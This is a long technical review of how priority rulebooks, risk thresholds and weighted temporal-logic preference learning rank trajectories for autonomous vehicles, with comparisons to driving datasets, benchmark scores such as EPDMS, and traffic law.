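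The fitted model could then predict circular preferences. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a noise parameter of 50, it predicts that about 88% of viewers prefer B to A, 88% prefer C to B, and 73% prefer A to C. A group of consistent people who disagree with each other can also produce such majorities, so finding them would not prove that individuals choose in circles. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask the same people about all three pairs several times, as Tversky did.

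A safer way to use the method in a car would be to estimate the tolerance from pairs in which one trajectory obeys the rule, then give the planner that number as a threshold. The two repairs agree on those pairs, and the planner's ranking would stay consistent on all others.

### Finished clips and uncertain plans

Annotators see how each encounter ends, but a planner has to choose beforehand. If a clip shows a car passing pedestrians safely, the collision score is zero, even though there was some chance, when the car's path was planned, that one of them would step into the road.

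Under a strict order, this chance can determine the decision by itself. Suppose one trajectory has a collision risk of 2 in 10 million, and another has a risk of 1 in 10 million but requires the car to stop in a busy lane. If the planner scores collisions by their probability, it will stop. Exact ties in risk are rare, so the lower rules would almost never affect the decision.

Wongpiromsarn addresses this by giving each rule r a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The risk measure summarizes the violation scores that a planned trajectory τ could lead to, and the new score is

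r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r, τ) − γ, 0).

This is the threshold repair again, applied to risks instead of finished violations, so the ranking stays free of circles.

An engineer can choose a different risk measure for each rule. The expected value is the average score, and the worst case is the highest possible score. Value at Risk at level 0.99 is the lowest score that the trajectory has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. Conditional Value at Risk at the same level is the average score in the worst 1% of cases, so it also depends on how bad those cases are.

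Wongpiromsarn's example shows how much these choices matter. A car travelling at 15 m/s is 25 m from a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them steps into the road. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some pedestrians think it is yielding. The collision score is the square of the impact speed, so it is 225 if the car keeps its speed and 175 if it brakes gently. The car can also avoid a collision, even if someone steps out, by braking hard enough to stop in time or by keeping its speed and moving 1 m out of its lane.

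The expected collision score is 0.225 for keeping speed and 1.75 for slowing gently, so slowing looks almost eight times worse. In the worst case, slowing looks better because it scores 175 and keeping speed scores 225. Conditional Value at Risk can favor either action, depending on what share of the worst cases it averages. Over the worst 1% of cases, the average score is 22.5 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing, but over the worst 0.1%, it is 225 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing.

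The rulebook ranks pedestrian collisions first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them. This order is the same throughout the next table, but each of the four trajectories is best under at least one setting.

| Measure of collision risk | Acceptable collision risk | Acceptable lane deviation | Best trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at Risk, level 0.999 | 0 | Less than 1 m | Keep speed |
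| Worst case | 0 | Less than 1 m | Brake to a stop |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 m or more | Move over |
| Worst case | At least 175, below 225 | Less than 1 m | Slow gently |

Some of these settings would allow dangerous driving. The setting that favors gentle slowing treats an impact at 13.2 m/s, or about 48 km/h, as acceptable. Since the worst case doesn't depend on probability, a trajectory that was certain to hit a pedestrian at that speed would also satisfy the rule. The setting that favors keeping speed accepts any collision, however severe, if its probability is no more than 0.1%. At that probability, a car that passed ten such groups a day would hit someone about every hundred days. The probabilities are only illustrative, but a threshold for a single maneuver has to take into account how often cars perform it.

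*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* tests the approach on a simulated highway merge, in which the car has to move into a gap between two vehicles. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, not to make the vehicle behind brake hard, to keep a three-second gap, and to drive comfortably. For each plan, the software simulates 200 versions of how the other drivers might respond. The software first found a plan that brought the rear vehicle's braking within its threshold. Reducing the braking further did not count as an improvement, so the software used the remaining time to reduce the comfort violation from 0.46 to 0.40.

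The thresholds in this test are fixed and do not come from human judgments. For the three-second rule, the test accepts an average shortfall of up to 2 seconds in the worst tenth of cases, which leaves a gap of about one second. For collisions, the score is how far the vehicles overlap, and the test accepts an average of up to 1.5 cm over the worst 10 of the 200 simulations. One simulated crash with a 15 cm overlap would therefore count the same as no crash. Wongpiromsarn leaves it to future work to learn the thresholds and priorities from expert driving or observed safety outcomes.

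### What people would have to judge

The Reasonable Crowd's votes cannot be used to set these risk thresholds, because preferring a harmless pass to a crash doesn't show how large a chance of a crash people would accept.

Annotators would have to compare risks. Researchers could describe one car that keeps its speed past pedestrians and hits someone in a given share of encounters, and another that brakes hard every time and never hits anyone. They could then vary that share to find when people begin to prefer braking. To learn which risk measure fits people's judgments, they could compare risks with the same expected score. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an impact at 15 m/s has the same expected score as a 1 in 100 chance of one at about 4.7 m/s. Someone who goes by expected score would be indifferent, while someone who worries most about the worst cases would choose the slower impact.

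People find very small probabilities hard to judge, and real collision risks are much smaller still. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that it is often easier to decide which of two traffic situations is more dangerous than to give either one an accurate collision probability. Clips that stop before the outcome would suit these comparisons because viewers could not rely on hindsight. But the comparisons only rank situations by danger. To set a threshold, researchers would also have to ask which situations are acceptable, then use crash records or simulations to estimate the collision risk at the limit of what people accept.

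## Learning preferences while traffic rules stay fixed

A rulebook fitted to people's choices can reproduce their bad habits. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign without stopping completely. Rolling stops are illegal, but drivers sometimes prefer them. If viewers often chose clips with rolling stops, a fitted ranking could put a smooth ride above the duty to stop.

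Karagulle and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute, avoid this by writing the traffic rules as a fixed formula and using people's choices only to help rank the trajectories that satisfy it. The Reasonable Crowd combined many people's judgments into one verdict, whereas Karagulle and colleagues want to adapt a car to a single user. Two people may both want the car to stop at the sign and still disagree about how early it should brake.

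### Traffic rules as a formula

The formula uses signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measurements that change over time, such as a car's position and speed. Its basic statements are inequalities. For example, "The car is at least 2 m from the pedestrian" is written as d − 2 ≥ 0, where d is the distance in meters. Words such as "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" build longer rules from these statements.

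The logic also assigns each trajectory a number, called its robustness, for how well it satisfies the formula. For a basic inequality, the robustness is simply the margin, here d − 2. Longer formulas combine the margins:

- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Always A" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually A" the largest.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

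If the distances at three moments are 5, 3 and 4 m, the margins are 3, 1 and 2 m, so "always at least 2 m away" has a robustness of 1. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the robustness is positive and breaks it if the robustness is negative.

A rulebook's violation score is zero whenever a rule is kept, so two trajectories that keep every rule tie. Robustness can take different positive values for those trajectories, which makes it possible to learn from lawful driving alone. The Reasonable Crowd dataset would be of little use for this, since nearly all its trajectories break at least one rule.

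### Why learning cannot overturn the rules

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, added weights to the logic, so that some parts of a formula could count for more than others. Karagulle and colleagues use a simpler version, which multiplies each value by a positive weight before taking the smallest or largest. For "A and B", the weighted robustness is

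r = min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the values for A and B. "Always" and "eventually" have a separate weight for each time step.

Suppose two rules must both hold. Trajectory A satisfies both with margins of (2, 1), and trajectory B with margins of (1, 2). Trajectory C satisfies the first rule by a wide margin but narrowly breaks the second.

| Trajectory | Margins | Robustness with weights (1, 1) | With weights (1, 3) | With weights (3, 1) |
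|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5 and −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

A and B tie when the weights are equal. A wins with weights of 1 and 3, and B wins with weights of 3 and 1, so a user's choice between them gives information about the weights. C always comes last because its robustness is −0.1 times the second weight, and so is negative for any positive weight. Adding up the margins instead would put C first, with a total of 4.9 against 3 for each of the others.

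The same holds for longer formulas. Multiplying a number by a positive weight never changes its sign. The smallest of several values is negative exactly when at least one of them is, and the largest is negative exactly when all of them are. The weights therefore don't change the sign at any step, from the innermost part of the formula outward, so a trajectory with negative robustness ranks below every trajectory with positive robustness, no matter what the user chose.

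A full stop needs special treatment because the logic expresses "speed equals zero" as v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0, and the smaller of v and −v is never above zero. Even a car that stopped perfectly would have a robustness of zero, so all the lawful trajectories would tie. The team replaces the speed condition with a signal that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it is moving. The rest of the formula then ranks the cars that stopped, and a rolling stop scores minus infinity no matter how smooth it is.

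The guarantee covers only what the formula contains. The team's stop-sign formula requires the car to halt before the sign, remain stationary and never roll backward. The pedestrian-crossing formula requires the car to stay behind the crosswalk until the pedestrian has gone and to keep to a speed limit. Neither formula includes other vehicles, so a trajectory could satisfy either one and still cause a crash.

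### Finding the weights

The best weights give the preferred trajectory the higher robustness in as many pairs as possible. Weights between 0 and 1 are enough because multiplying all the outermost weights by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged.

Karagulle and colleagues tried two ways of searching for weights. Random sampling draws 1,000 sets of weights and keeps the set that matches the most choices. Gradient search starts from one set and repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that improves the fit. It needs smooth approximations of the smallest and largest values, which can weaken the safety guarantee if they are too loose. It can also get stuck at weights that fit better than similar weights but are not the best overall, so the team ran it from 11 starting points.

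If a user prefers a rolling stop to a full one, no weights can match that choice, so the search fits as many of the other pairs as it can.

### The pilot study

Eight people aged 25 to 35, six of them men, took part in a pilot study with two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, the team simulated 100 trajectories that satisfied the formula and made 50 pairs whose trajectories differed enough for people to tell them apart. It fitted the weights to 35 of each participant's choices and tested them on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits.

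For comparison, the team trained a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes. Both used the unweighted robustness and a frequency analysis of the car's measurements. The table shows how often each method agreed with the participants.

| Method | Stop sign, training pairs | Stop sign, test pairs | Crossing, training pairs | Crossing, test pairs |
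|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradient search | 80.2% | 72.4% | Too slow to run | Too slow to run |
| Bradley–Terry model | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

With random sampling, the weighted formula did about as well as the support vector machine at the stop sign and 2.7 points better at the crossing. The participants made only 400 choices per scenario, so that lead corresponds to about 11 choices. The team asked the stop-sign questions twice, and every method was worse at predicting new choices for participants who answered less consistently.

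The guarantee could not have reduced accuracy here because every clip was lawful. Participants never had the chance to choose a rolling stop, so the study does not show how often people want one or how they would react to a car that never makes one.

A separate test at the stop sign used models fitted to one participant's choices. The team simulated 100 trajectories that broke the rule and paired each with a lawful one. After training only on pairs in which both trajectories were lawful, the Bradley–Terry model picked the lawful trajectory in 40% of the mixed pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. When the team added 50 of the mixed pairs to the training data, the Bradley–Terry model picked the lawful trajectory in 87% of the remaining pairs and the support vector machine in 100%. The weighted formula picked it in 100% of pairs both times, as its mathematics guarantees.

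The two comparison models did poorly partly because of the information they received. In an earlier draft, *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, they used only the frequency analysis and picked the lawful trajectory in 17% and 15% of the pairs. Their training data also contained no violations, so they could learn little about avoiding them.

The team did not test a simpler safeguard, in which software could check every trajectory against the formula, reject those that break it, and let any model rank the rest. This would also score 100%. The weighted formula has the advantage of combining both steps in one expression, which planning software can use directly to search for the trajectory with the highest robustness.

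### When every option breaks a rule

Keeping the traffic rules fixed does not help to decide which of two violations is better. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that must reach its goal within seven time steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area. It can drive through the blocked area or leave its lane, and either way it breaks a rule at two of the eight time points. The two trajectories score equally if both rules have the same weight, but leaving the lane scores better if avoiding the blocked area has the larger weight.

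This resembles a priority order, but enough of a minor violation can still outweigh a major one. Their example averages violations over time. Suppose the weight on the blocked area is three times the weight on the lane. One time point in the blocked area counts as 3 and four time points outside the lane count as 4, so the car drives through the blocked area. A rulebook that ranked the blocked area first would never allow this. But such a trade-off could match the judgments of the viewers who accepted a slight stray onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a very close pass.

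The version that Karagulle and colleagues use takes only the worst weighted violation into account and, like the maximum in TORQ, ignores smaller ones.

Weights learned from lawful driving can even favor the wrong rule in an emergency. In the earlier example, a user who chose A preferred the trajectory with more room to spare on the first rule. To match that choice, the second rule needs the larger weight, because a large weight makes a positive margin less likely to be the smallest. But a large weight also lowers the score of a violation. With weights of 1 and 3, breaking the first rule by one unit scores −1 and breaking the second by one unit scores −3. The car would therefore break the first rule, even though the user wanted more room on that rule.

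The 2020 version avoids this reversal. It gives each rule a share of the total importance, then multiplies a violation by that share and a positive margin by one minus the share, so a more important rule has more influence in both cases. But choices between lawful trajectories don't show which rule a user would rather break, so a car would still need a separate ranking for emergencies.

### Learning from a dozen questions

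Participants in the pilot study found 50 questions tiring. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, a follow-up by Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues also from 2024, reduces the number to at most 12 by choosing each question based on the previous answers.

The method starts with randomly chosen weight settings, all treated as equally likely. For each setting, it predicts the user's answers with the Bradley–Terry model, using e^r as a trajectory's strength, where r is the trajectory's weighted robustness under that setting. After each answer, the method raises the probability of the settings that predicted it and lowers the probability of the rest. The next question is the one expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. Questioning stops when one setting's probability reaches at least 99%, or after twelve questions.

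In tests with simulated users, the method typically needed 10 questions to identify the right weights, compared with about 25 when it picked questions at random. The team then tested it on 11 people in a driving simulator, with one scenario at a pedestrian crossing and another involving overtaking on a highway. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 trajectories for each scenario, following simple instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious".

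The formulas also contained rules about comfort and overtaking that any sensibly driven car would satisfy. These rules added more weights to adjust, so the formulas could represent more preferences. However, the simulator did not move during the study, so participants could not feel the acceleration that the comfort rules were about.

The fitted weights agreed with 94% of the answers used to find them. For validation, each participant then compared the trajectory that the model rated highest with the lowest-rated one, the middle one and a random one. The model was right on about 50 of 63 questions (79%). Where it had reached 99% confidence, it was right 86% of the time. In the other four cases, it was right on about 6 of 12 questions, no better than guessing. The confidence level is therefore useful for deciding when a car should keep its standard settings. But the model would probably score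 below 79% on ordinary pairs, because comparing the highest-rated trajectory with the lowest is an easy test.

The fitted rankings differed widely between people. One participant's weights ranked one trajectory second and a similar-looking one eleventh, while another participant's weights ranked them thirteenth and fifth. Neither participant had compared these two trajectories directly, so part of the difference could come from weights that their answers did not determine.

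In the study, one trajectory ranked fourth for a participant but fell to last place when the team added a little random noise to its measurements, because the noise made it violate the traffic-rule formula. Karagulle and colleagues count this sensitivity to violations as an advantage, but in a real car, sensor noise could have the same effect on a good plan.

### Searching for the best possible weights

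Random sampling may miss the best weights, and it doesn't show how much better they would be than the ones it found. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, November 2025) presents an exact method. The problem is very hard for optimization software, mainly because weights at different levels of a formula multiply each other.

The method first removes every part of the formula that cannot affect a trajectory's robustness, whatever the weights. For example, if A is positive and B is negative, the value of "A or B" always comes from A, so the method removes B. The remaining values all have the same sign, so the method can take logarithms of their absolute values. This turns products into sums, since log(wr) = log w + log r, without changing which of two positive values is larger. For negative values, the method reverses the comparison.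 The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which software can find a provably best solution.

The safety guarantee is the same as before. If the software finishes, no other weights for that formula can match more of the user's choices, but the weights may still predict new choices poorly. In a robot navigation test with only five pairs, reversing one answer changed the robot's path. The paper presents this as responsiveness to small changes in preference, but one careless answer could have the same effect.

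The larger test used Formula 1 races at Monza and involved neither traffic law nor human judgments. The formula covered starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car in front. The method learned weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 finishing orders and predicted the 2025 order. The table shows the percentage of pairs of cars each method ordered correctly.

| Cars and formula | Method | Training races | 2025 race |
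|---|---|---|---|
| Without cars that failed to start or finish | Random sampling | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Without cars that failed to start or finish | New method | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| All cars | Random sampling | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| All cars | New method | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| All cars, no lap times in the formula | Random sampling | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| All cars, no lap times in the formula | New method | 90.2% | 64.7% |

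The new method always fitted the training races better, but it clearly led on the 2025 race in only one of the three comparisons. Even there, the random-sampling results varied by about 10 points from run to run, which is more than the lead. Without lap times, the new method fitted the old races so closely that it predicted the new one much worse. The team also stopped the software after four hours, so even the training results may not be the best possible. For a car that learns from a dozen answers, avoiding overfitting is probably more important than fitting those answers closely.

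A formula may be unable to match a user's ranking, whatever its weights. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, consider two rules joined by "and" and four trajectories with margins of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Changing the weights produces only about a quarter of the 24 possible rankings. No weights rank the two most lopsided trajectories, the first and last, above the other two, so the formula cannot represent a user who prefers them.

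Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", removes this limit. "The rules hold or the rules hold" has the same legal meaning, but each copy has its own weights, and together they can produce all 24 rankings. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings. An engineer can therefore let a formula represent more preferences without changing which trajectories are lawful, although learning the more flexible weights takes more answers.

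## Newer collections of human judgments about driving

The Reasonable Crowd clips contain no traffic lights or stop signs, and the annotators gave no reasons for their choices. Five collections from 2025 and 2026 fill some of these gaps. All five start from recordings of real traffic, though many of the trajectories people judged were computer-generated.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents ratings of possible trajectories in rare situations recorded by cars of the robotaxi company Waymo. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares human drivers' trajectories with alternatives. The clip-grading system *DriveJudge* came with its own labels for reasonable and unreasonable driving. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records why the alternatives to a car's action were worse. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer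 and colleagues, 2026) includes a small survey with animated overhead views.

| Collection | Scenes | Human judgments | Who judged | Task | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 479 with public ratings | 1,437 ratings | Trained raters | Rate three trajectories from 0 to 10 | No method described |
| Song and colleagues | NAVSIM test scenes | 1,166 pairs | The paper's main author | Choose the better trajectory | Ambiguous pairs dropped; agreement not measured |
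| *DriveJudge* | 10,732 segments | One label per segment, applied to 33,577 two-second windows | Human annotators | Say whether the driving is reasonable, and why | No method described |
| Huang and colleagues | 20,000 clips | About 57,000 moments | Experts correcting a model's draft | Check the car's action, the reasons and the alternatives | A second expert audits; unresolved cases dropped |
| Pohl and colleagues | 7 | 146 votes | 21 survey participants | Choose the better of two trajectories | Every vote counts |

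### Judges who followed a set order

Waymo's raters started each trajectory at 10 points. They deducted 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more if a trajectory had several faults. A near miss therefore loses 2 points, the same as a breach of traffic law, or as needless braking and a pointless lane change together. A priority order fitted to these ratings would largely reproduce the rubric, not the raters' own priorities.

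Song and colleagues objected that without a public rubric, outsiders could not tell how a 7 differs from an 8. Xu and colleagues give the rubric in their paper, but the labels they describe are overall scores, so an 8 can mean either one illegal maneuver or two minor faults.

The Waymo scenes include traffic lights and stop signs. For each scene, the raters picked one good trajectory and two that behaved differently, but the three trajectories didn't have to involve a conflict between rules. According to Huang and colleagues, the dataset also has no annotated objects or maps, so to score the rules, researchers would have to estimate distances to other road users from the camera images.

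nuReasoning is richer in this respect. Its clips include maps, traffic-light states and the positions of other road users. Motional's engineers chose them from 10,000 hours of driving logs, as Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, reports. For each selected moment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted an explanation of what the car did and labeled alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Experts then corrected the drafts. In an example from Motional (2026), a car stops in a construction zone at night because a small animal is crossing ahead. The annotation rejects other routes because of the construction barriers and the animal's unknown speed and direction.

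Helou and colleagues had recommended collecting reasons, but the reasons in this collection follow an order that the designers fixed in advance. The instructions rank collision avoidance first, then traffic regulations, then road geometry and comfort, and finally efficiency, and the risk labels use the same hierarchy. A priority order fitted to these reasons and labels would mostly reproduce the designers' order. Before making corrections, the experts agreed with 76% of the model's draft labels on alternatives. This agreement measures how well the model applied the guidelines, so it doesn't show whether people would choose the same priorities.

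The instructions also tell the model to treat the recorded driving as correct. If a traffic signal seems to contradict what the car did, the model has to interpret the scene so that the driving makes sense. A reviewer might catch an excuse for running a red light, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking cannot eliminate hindsight effects. The annotations also describe the alternatives only in words, such as "left lane change", so researchers would have to simulate a trajectory for each one before they could score its rule violations.

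### Priorities inside benchmark scores

Driving benchmarks also rank violations, although their designers don't call the ranking a rulebook. nuPlan, Motional's planning benchmark, lets driving software control a simulated car. NAVSIM uses recordings from nuPlan and grades a single four-second plan. Both multiply penalties for the worst violations by a weighted average of scores for everything else.

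*CaRL* (2025) describes the nuPlan version, which penalizes at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and getting stuck. The average combines route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2.

NAVSIM's newer score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the formula:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

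The four multipliers cover at-fault collisions (NC), the drivable area (DAC), driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). The average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC). Each value ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

Suppose a truck blocks part of the lane. In this invented example, time to collision and comfort are perfect for the first two trajectories.

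| Trajectory | Multipliers | Progress | Lane keeping | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves over the line to pass | All 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 13.75/16 = 0.86 |
| Creeps past inside the lane | All 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 14/16 = 0.88 |
| Drives over an empty sidewalk | DAC is 0 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian | NC is 0 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 0 |

The car that creeps past scores slightly higher. Failing the lane-keeping rule lowers the score by 2/16, and each 0.1 of progress raises it by 0.5/16, so leaving the lane raises the score only if it gains more than 0.4 in progress. No gain would justify leaving the lane under a rulebook that ranks lane keeping above progress, while any gain would justify it under the opposite order.

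The multipliers act like the top level of a rulebook only until a car breaks one of the rules they cover. After that, the score is the same whether the car drives onto an empty sidewalk or injures a pedestrian. A rulebook with harm to people at the top would still rank the injury as worse.

A collision doesn't always bring the score to zero, either. In the original version, defined in *NAVSIM* (2024), hitting a stationary object only halves the score. That version averages progress, time to collision and comfort with weights of 5, 5 and 2. Suppose one car clips a traffic cone and fails on time to collision, but has perfect progress and comfort. It scores 0.5 × 7/12, or 0.29. Another car brakes hard and just misses the cone, with progress of 0.3 and zero for both time to collision and comfort. It scores 1.5/12, or 0.13, so it ranks below the car that hit the cone.

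The weights came from an existing planner and the 2023 nuPlan competition, not from people's judgments of driving. *NAVSIM* defends them by showing that equal weights would have left the top three entries in its own competition in the same order. But those rankings average over thousands of scenes, so they provide little evidence about whether the weights pick the right trajectory in any one scene. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges that nuPlan's metrics reward conservative driving, and that planners that avoid collisions and stay on the road may outscore those designed to drive like people.

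Huang and colleagues address this in nuReasoning's own score, which includes a weighted average of similarity to the recorded drive (50%), progress (30%) and comfort (20%). Collisions and leaving the drivable area remain multipliers. This brings the score closer to human driving, but it doesn't show which rules the drivers put first.

### Where EPDMS and people disagree

In about 13% of NAVSIM's test scenes, the human driver fails EPDMS's lane-keeping rule by staying more than half a meter from the center of the lane for over two seconds. Song and colleagues suspected that many of these drivers had good reasons, and built their pairs from scenes in which the human scored poorly on lane keeping or progress. Each pair consists of the human's trajectory and one from a fixed library.

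EPDMS picked the preferred trajectory in only 41.4% of the 1,166 test pairs, which is worse than chance. The team looked for scenes where it expected the score to fail, so this figure doesn't measure how often EPDMS is right in ordinary traffic. The dataset also has 4,564 training pairs, which people did not label. The team assumed that the human's trajectory was better in 2,626 of them and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest.

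In 663 of the test pairs, one trajectory keeps its lane, the other makes more progress, and both score perfectly on every other part of the score. These conflicts between two rules are especially useful because Chang and colleagues had to leave progress out of their comparison with the 2021 crowd.

The labeler preferred the human's trajectory in 608 of the 663 pairs (92%), both when the human had left the lane to keep moving and when the human had stayed in it and lost progress. No fixed order of the two rules fits both cases well. Ranking progress higher would match most of the pairs in which the human left the lane but few of those in which the human stayed, and ranking lane keeping higher would do the opposite. The drivers were presumably reacting to something that neither rule measures, such as an obstacle ahead. Some of the library trajectories may also have looked unnatural, since nobody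 had designed them for the scene.

The official NAVSIM score may now do better on these pairs because it includes a filter, which the formula in Song and colleagues' paper lacks. As *DriveWLA* explains, the filter gives a plan full marks on most rules if the human driver scored zero on the same rule in the same scene. A human who left the lane would therefore lose no points for it and would win on progress. But the filter also covers traffic lights, so if the human ran a red light, a plan that did the same would lose no points either. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates results from before and after a correction to this filter.

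The other 503 test pairs differ only in progress, and the labeler preferred the slower human in 304 of them (60%). EPDMS always ranks the faster car higher in such pairs, so it got all 304 wrong.

*DriveJudge* later removed 304 test pairs as ambiguous, and EPDMS's accuracy on the remaining 862 was 56.5%. The removed pairs appear to be the same 304 pairs. Removing 304 errors and nothing else would raise EPDMS's accuracy from 41.4% to 56.0%. Also, a metric that always picks the human's trajectory matched 70.53% of the remaining pairs, or 608 of 862. The human had won exactly 608 pairs in the conflict between lane keeping and progress, which leaves no human wins among the pairs that differ only in progress. If this is right, the cleaned data contain only cases in which faster was better, and an order fitted to them would rank progress too high.

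*DriveJudge*'s own labels come from recordings in which human driving scored poorly on at least one rule. Annotators found it reasonable to cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, but objected to a driver who stayed in the opposite lane too long. EPDMS was poor at distinguishing reasonable from unreasonable driving. It would score a random reasonable clip higher than a random unreasonable one only about 58% of the time.

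These annotators judged single clips, so their labels don't show what they would have given up to keep a rule. Where *DriveJudge* switches a rule off, a rulebook would keep it in force and let a more important rule outweigh it. The labels are consistent with both approaches, though the annotators' written reasons could help decide between them. The clips include a driver running a red light, but none of *DriveJudge*'s seven rules concerns traffic lights.

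### Comparing orders on new votes

Nobody appears to have fitted a rulebook order to the Waymo, DriveCritic, DriveJudge or nuReasoning data. Pohl and colleagues came closest with their survey, which compared four lexicographic orders of three criteria: safety (avoiding collisions and staying off walkways), final distance from the target and path length.

Their preferred order puts safety first, distance second and path length last, and it matched 124 of the 146 votes (84.9%). Moving path length to second place reduced this to 72.6%. Putting distance above safety changed nothing, because those two criteria did not conflict in any pair.

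Only four of the seven pairs contain a conflict. In two of them, the safer trajectory was longer, and participants chose it in 41 of 42 votes. In the other two, the trajectory that ended nearer the target was longer, and participants chose it in 30 of 42 votes. The votes therefore support putting path length last, but they can't show whether safety ranks above reaching the target. Pohl and colleagues recognize that future scenarios need to test this. The survey also shares a problem with the 2021 clips. Seven of 20 people chose a trajectory that hit a cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the overhead view.

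The way Song and colleagues selected their pairs of trajectories may be the most useful part of the newer work for a rulebook. They searched for trajectories that differed on chosen rules and tied on the rest, which makes it much clearer which rules a vote reflects. Their pairs cover only lane keeping and progress, and one person judged them all. But the same search could pair a trajectory that runs a red light with one that leaves the lane, and several people could then judge each pair and explain their choices.

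## Do the rankings agree with traffic law?

A ranking can match most of the crowd's verdicts and still lead a car to break the law when a lawful alternative exists. But the rankings are hard to compare with traffic law because the law contains few priorities of the kind a rulebook needs. Most of the law's explicit priorities concern whose instructions a driver must follow.

### What traffic law ranks

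The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), often called the Vienna Convention, is the closest thing to an international traffic code. It binds states, which must bring their own road rules into line with it, and drivers follow those national rules. Under the convention, the directions of a police officer or other official directing traffic take precedence over everything else, so a driver whom an officer waves through a red light must go. Traffic lights take precedence over signs that regulate priority, and signs, lights and road markings take precedence over general traffic rules.

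This priority order ranks sources of instructions, whereas a rulebook ranks aims such as avoiding collisions and staying in lane. The order doesn't settle whether a car should squeeze past a parked van or cross the center line.

The convention also ranks a few individual rules, using the phrase "without prejudice to". For example, drivers must keep near the edge of the road on their own side, but without prejudice to the general duty in Article 7 to avoid endangering people, endangering or obstructing traffic, and damaging property. The same phrase puts Article 7 above the rules on overtaking and pedestrian crossings. Together, these clauses resemble a rulebook that leaves most pairs of rules unranked.

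Article 7 lists danger to people, obstruction and damage to property in a single sentence but doesn't rank them, and that ranking is what a rulebook most needs. It does require drivers to take extra care around pedestrians, cyclists, children, and elderly and disabled people.

Much of the rest depends on words that nobody can measure directly. An overtaking driver must leave a "sufficiently wide berth", and no driver may hold up others by traveling "abnormally slowly without proper cause". Drivers interpret these words on the road, and a court may later disagree. A rulebook needs a number for each, so an engineer who sets a clearance threshold is also interpreting the law.

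### Blocked roads and emergencies

When two rules conflict often enough, lawmakers usually write an exception, as they have for the double-parked truck. Britain's Highway Code, the official guide to the country's road rules, generally forbids drivers to cross a solid white center line on their side. But if the road is clear, they may cross it when necessary to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less.

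A driver who uses this exception breaks no rule. A rulebook can produce the same maneuver by ranking the need to get past a blockage above the rule against crossing the line, but it then counts a lawful act as a violation. The ranking may also allow drivers to cross the line where the exception doesn't, for instance to pass a cyclist riding at 15 mph.

For conflicts that no exception covers, many legal systems have a defense of necessity. Section 16 of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences, which applies to most traffic violations, is typical. It allows a person to break a rule to avert an immediate danger if there is no other way to avert it and the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed. The defense fails, for example, if the driver could have avoided the danger by braking. The court weighs the interests in the particular case, which is closer to a weighted sum than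 to a fixed order.

Germany has also written some priorities for automated cars into law. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must account for the importance of what is at stake, with human life first. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

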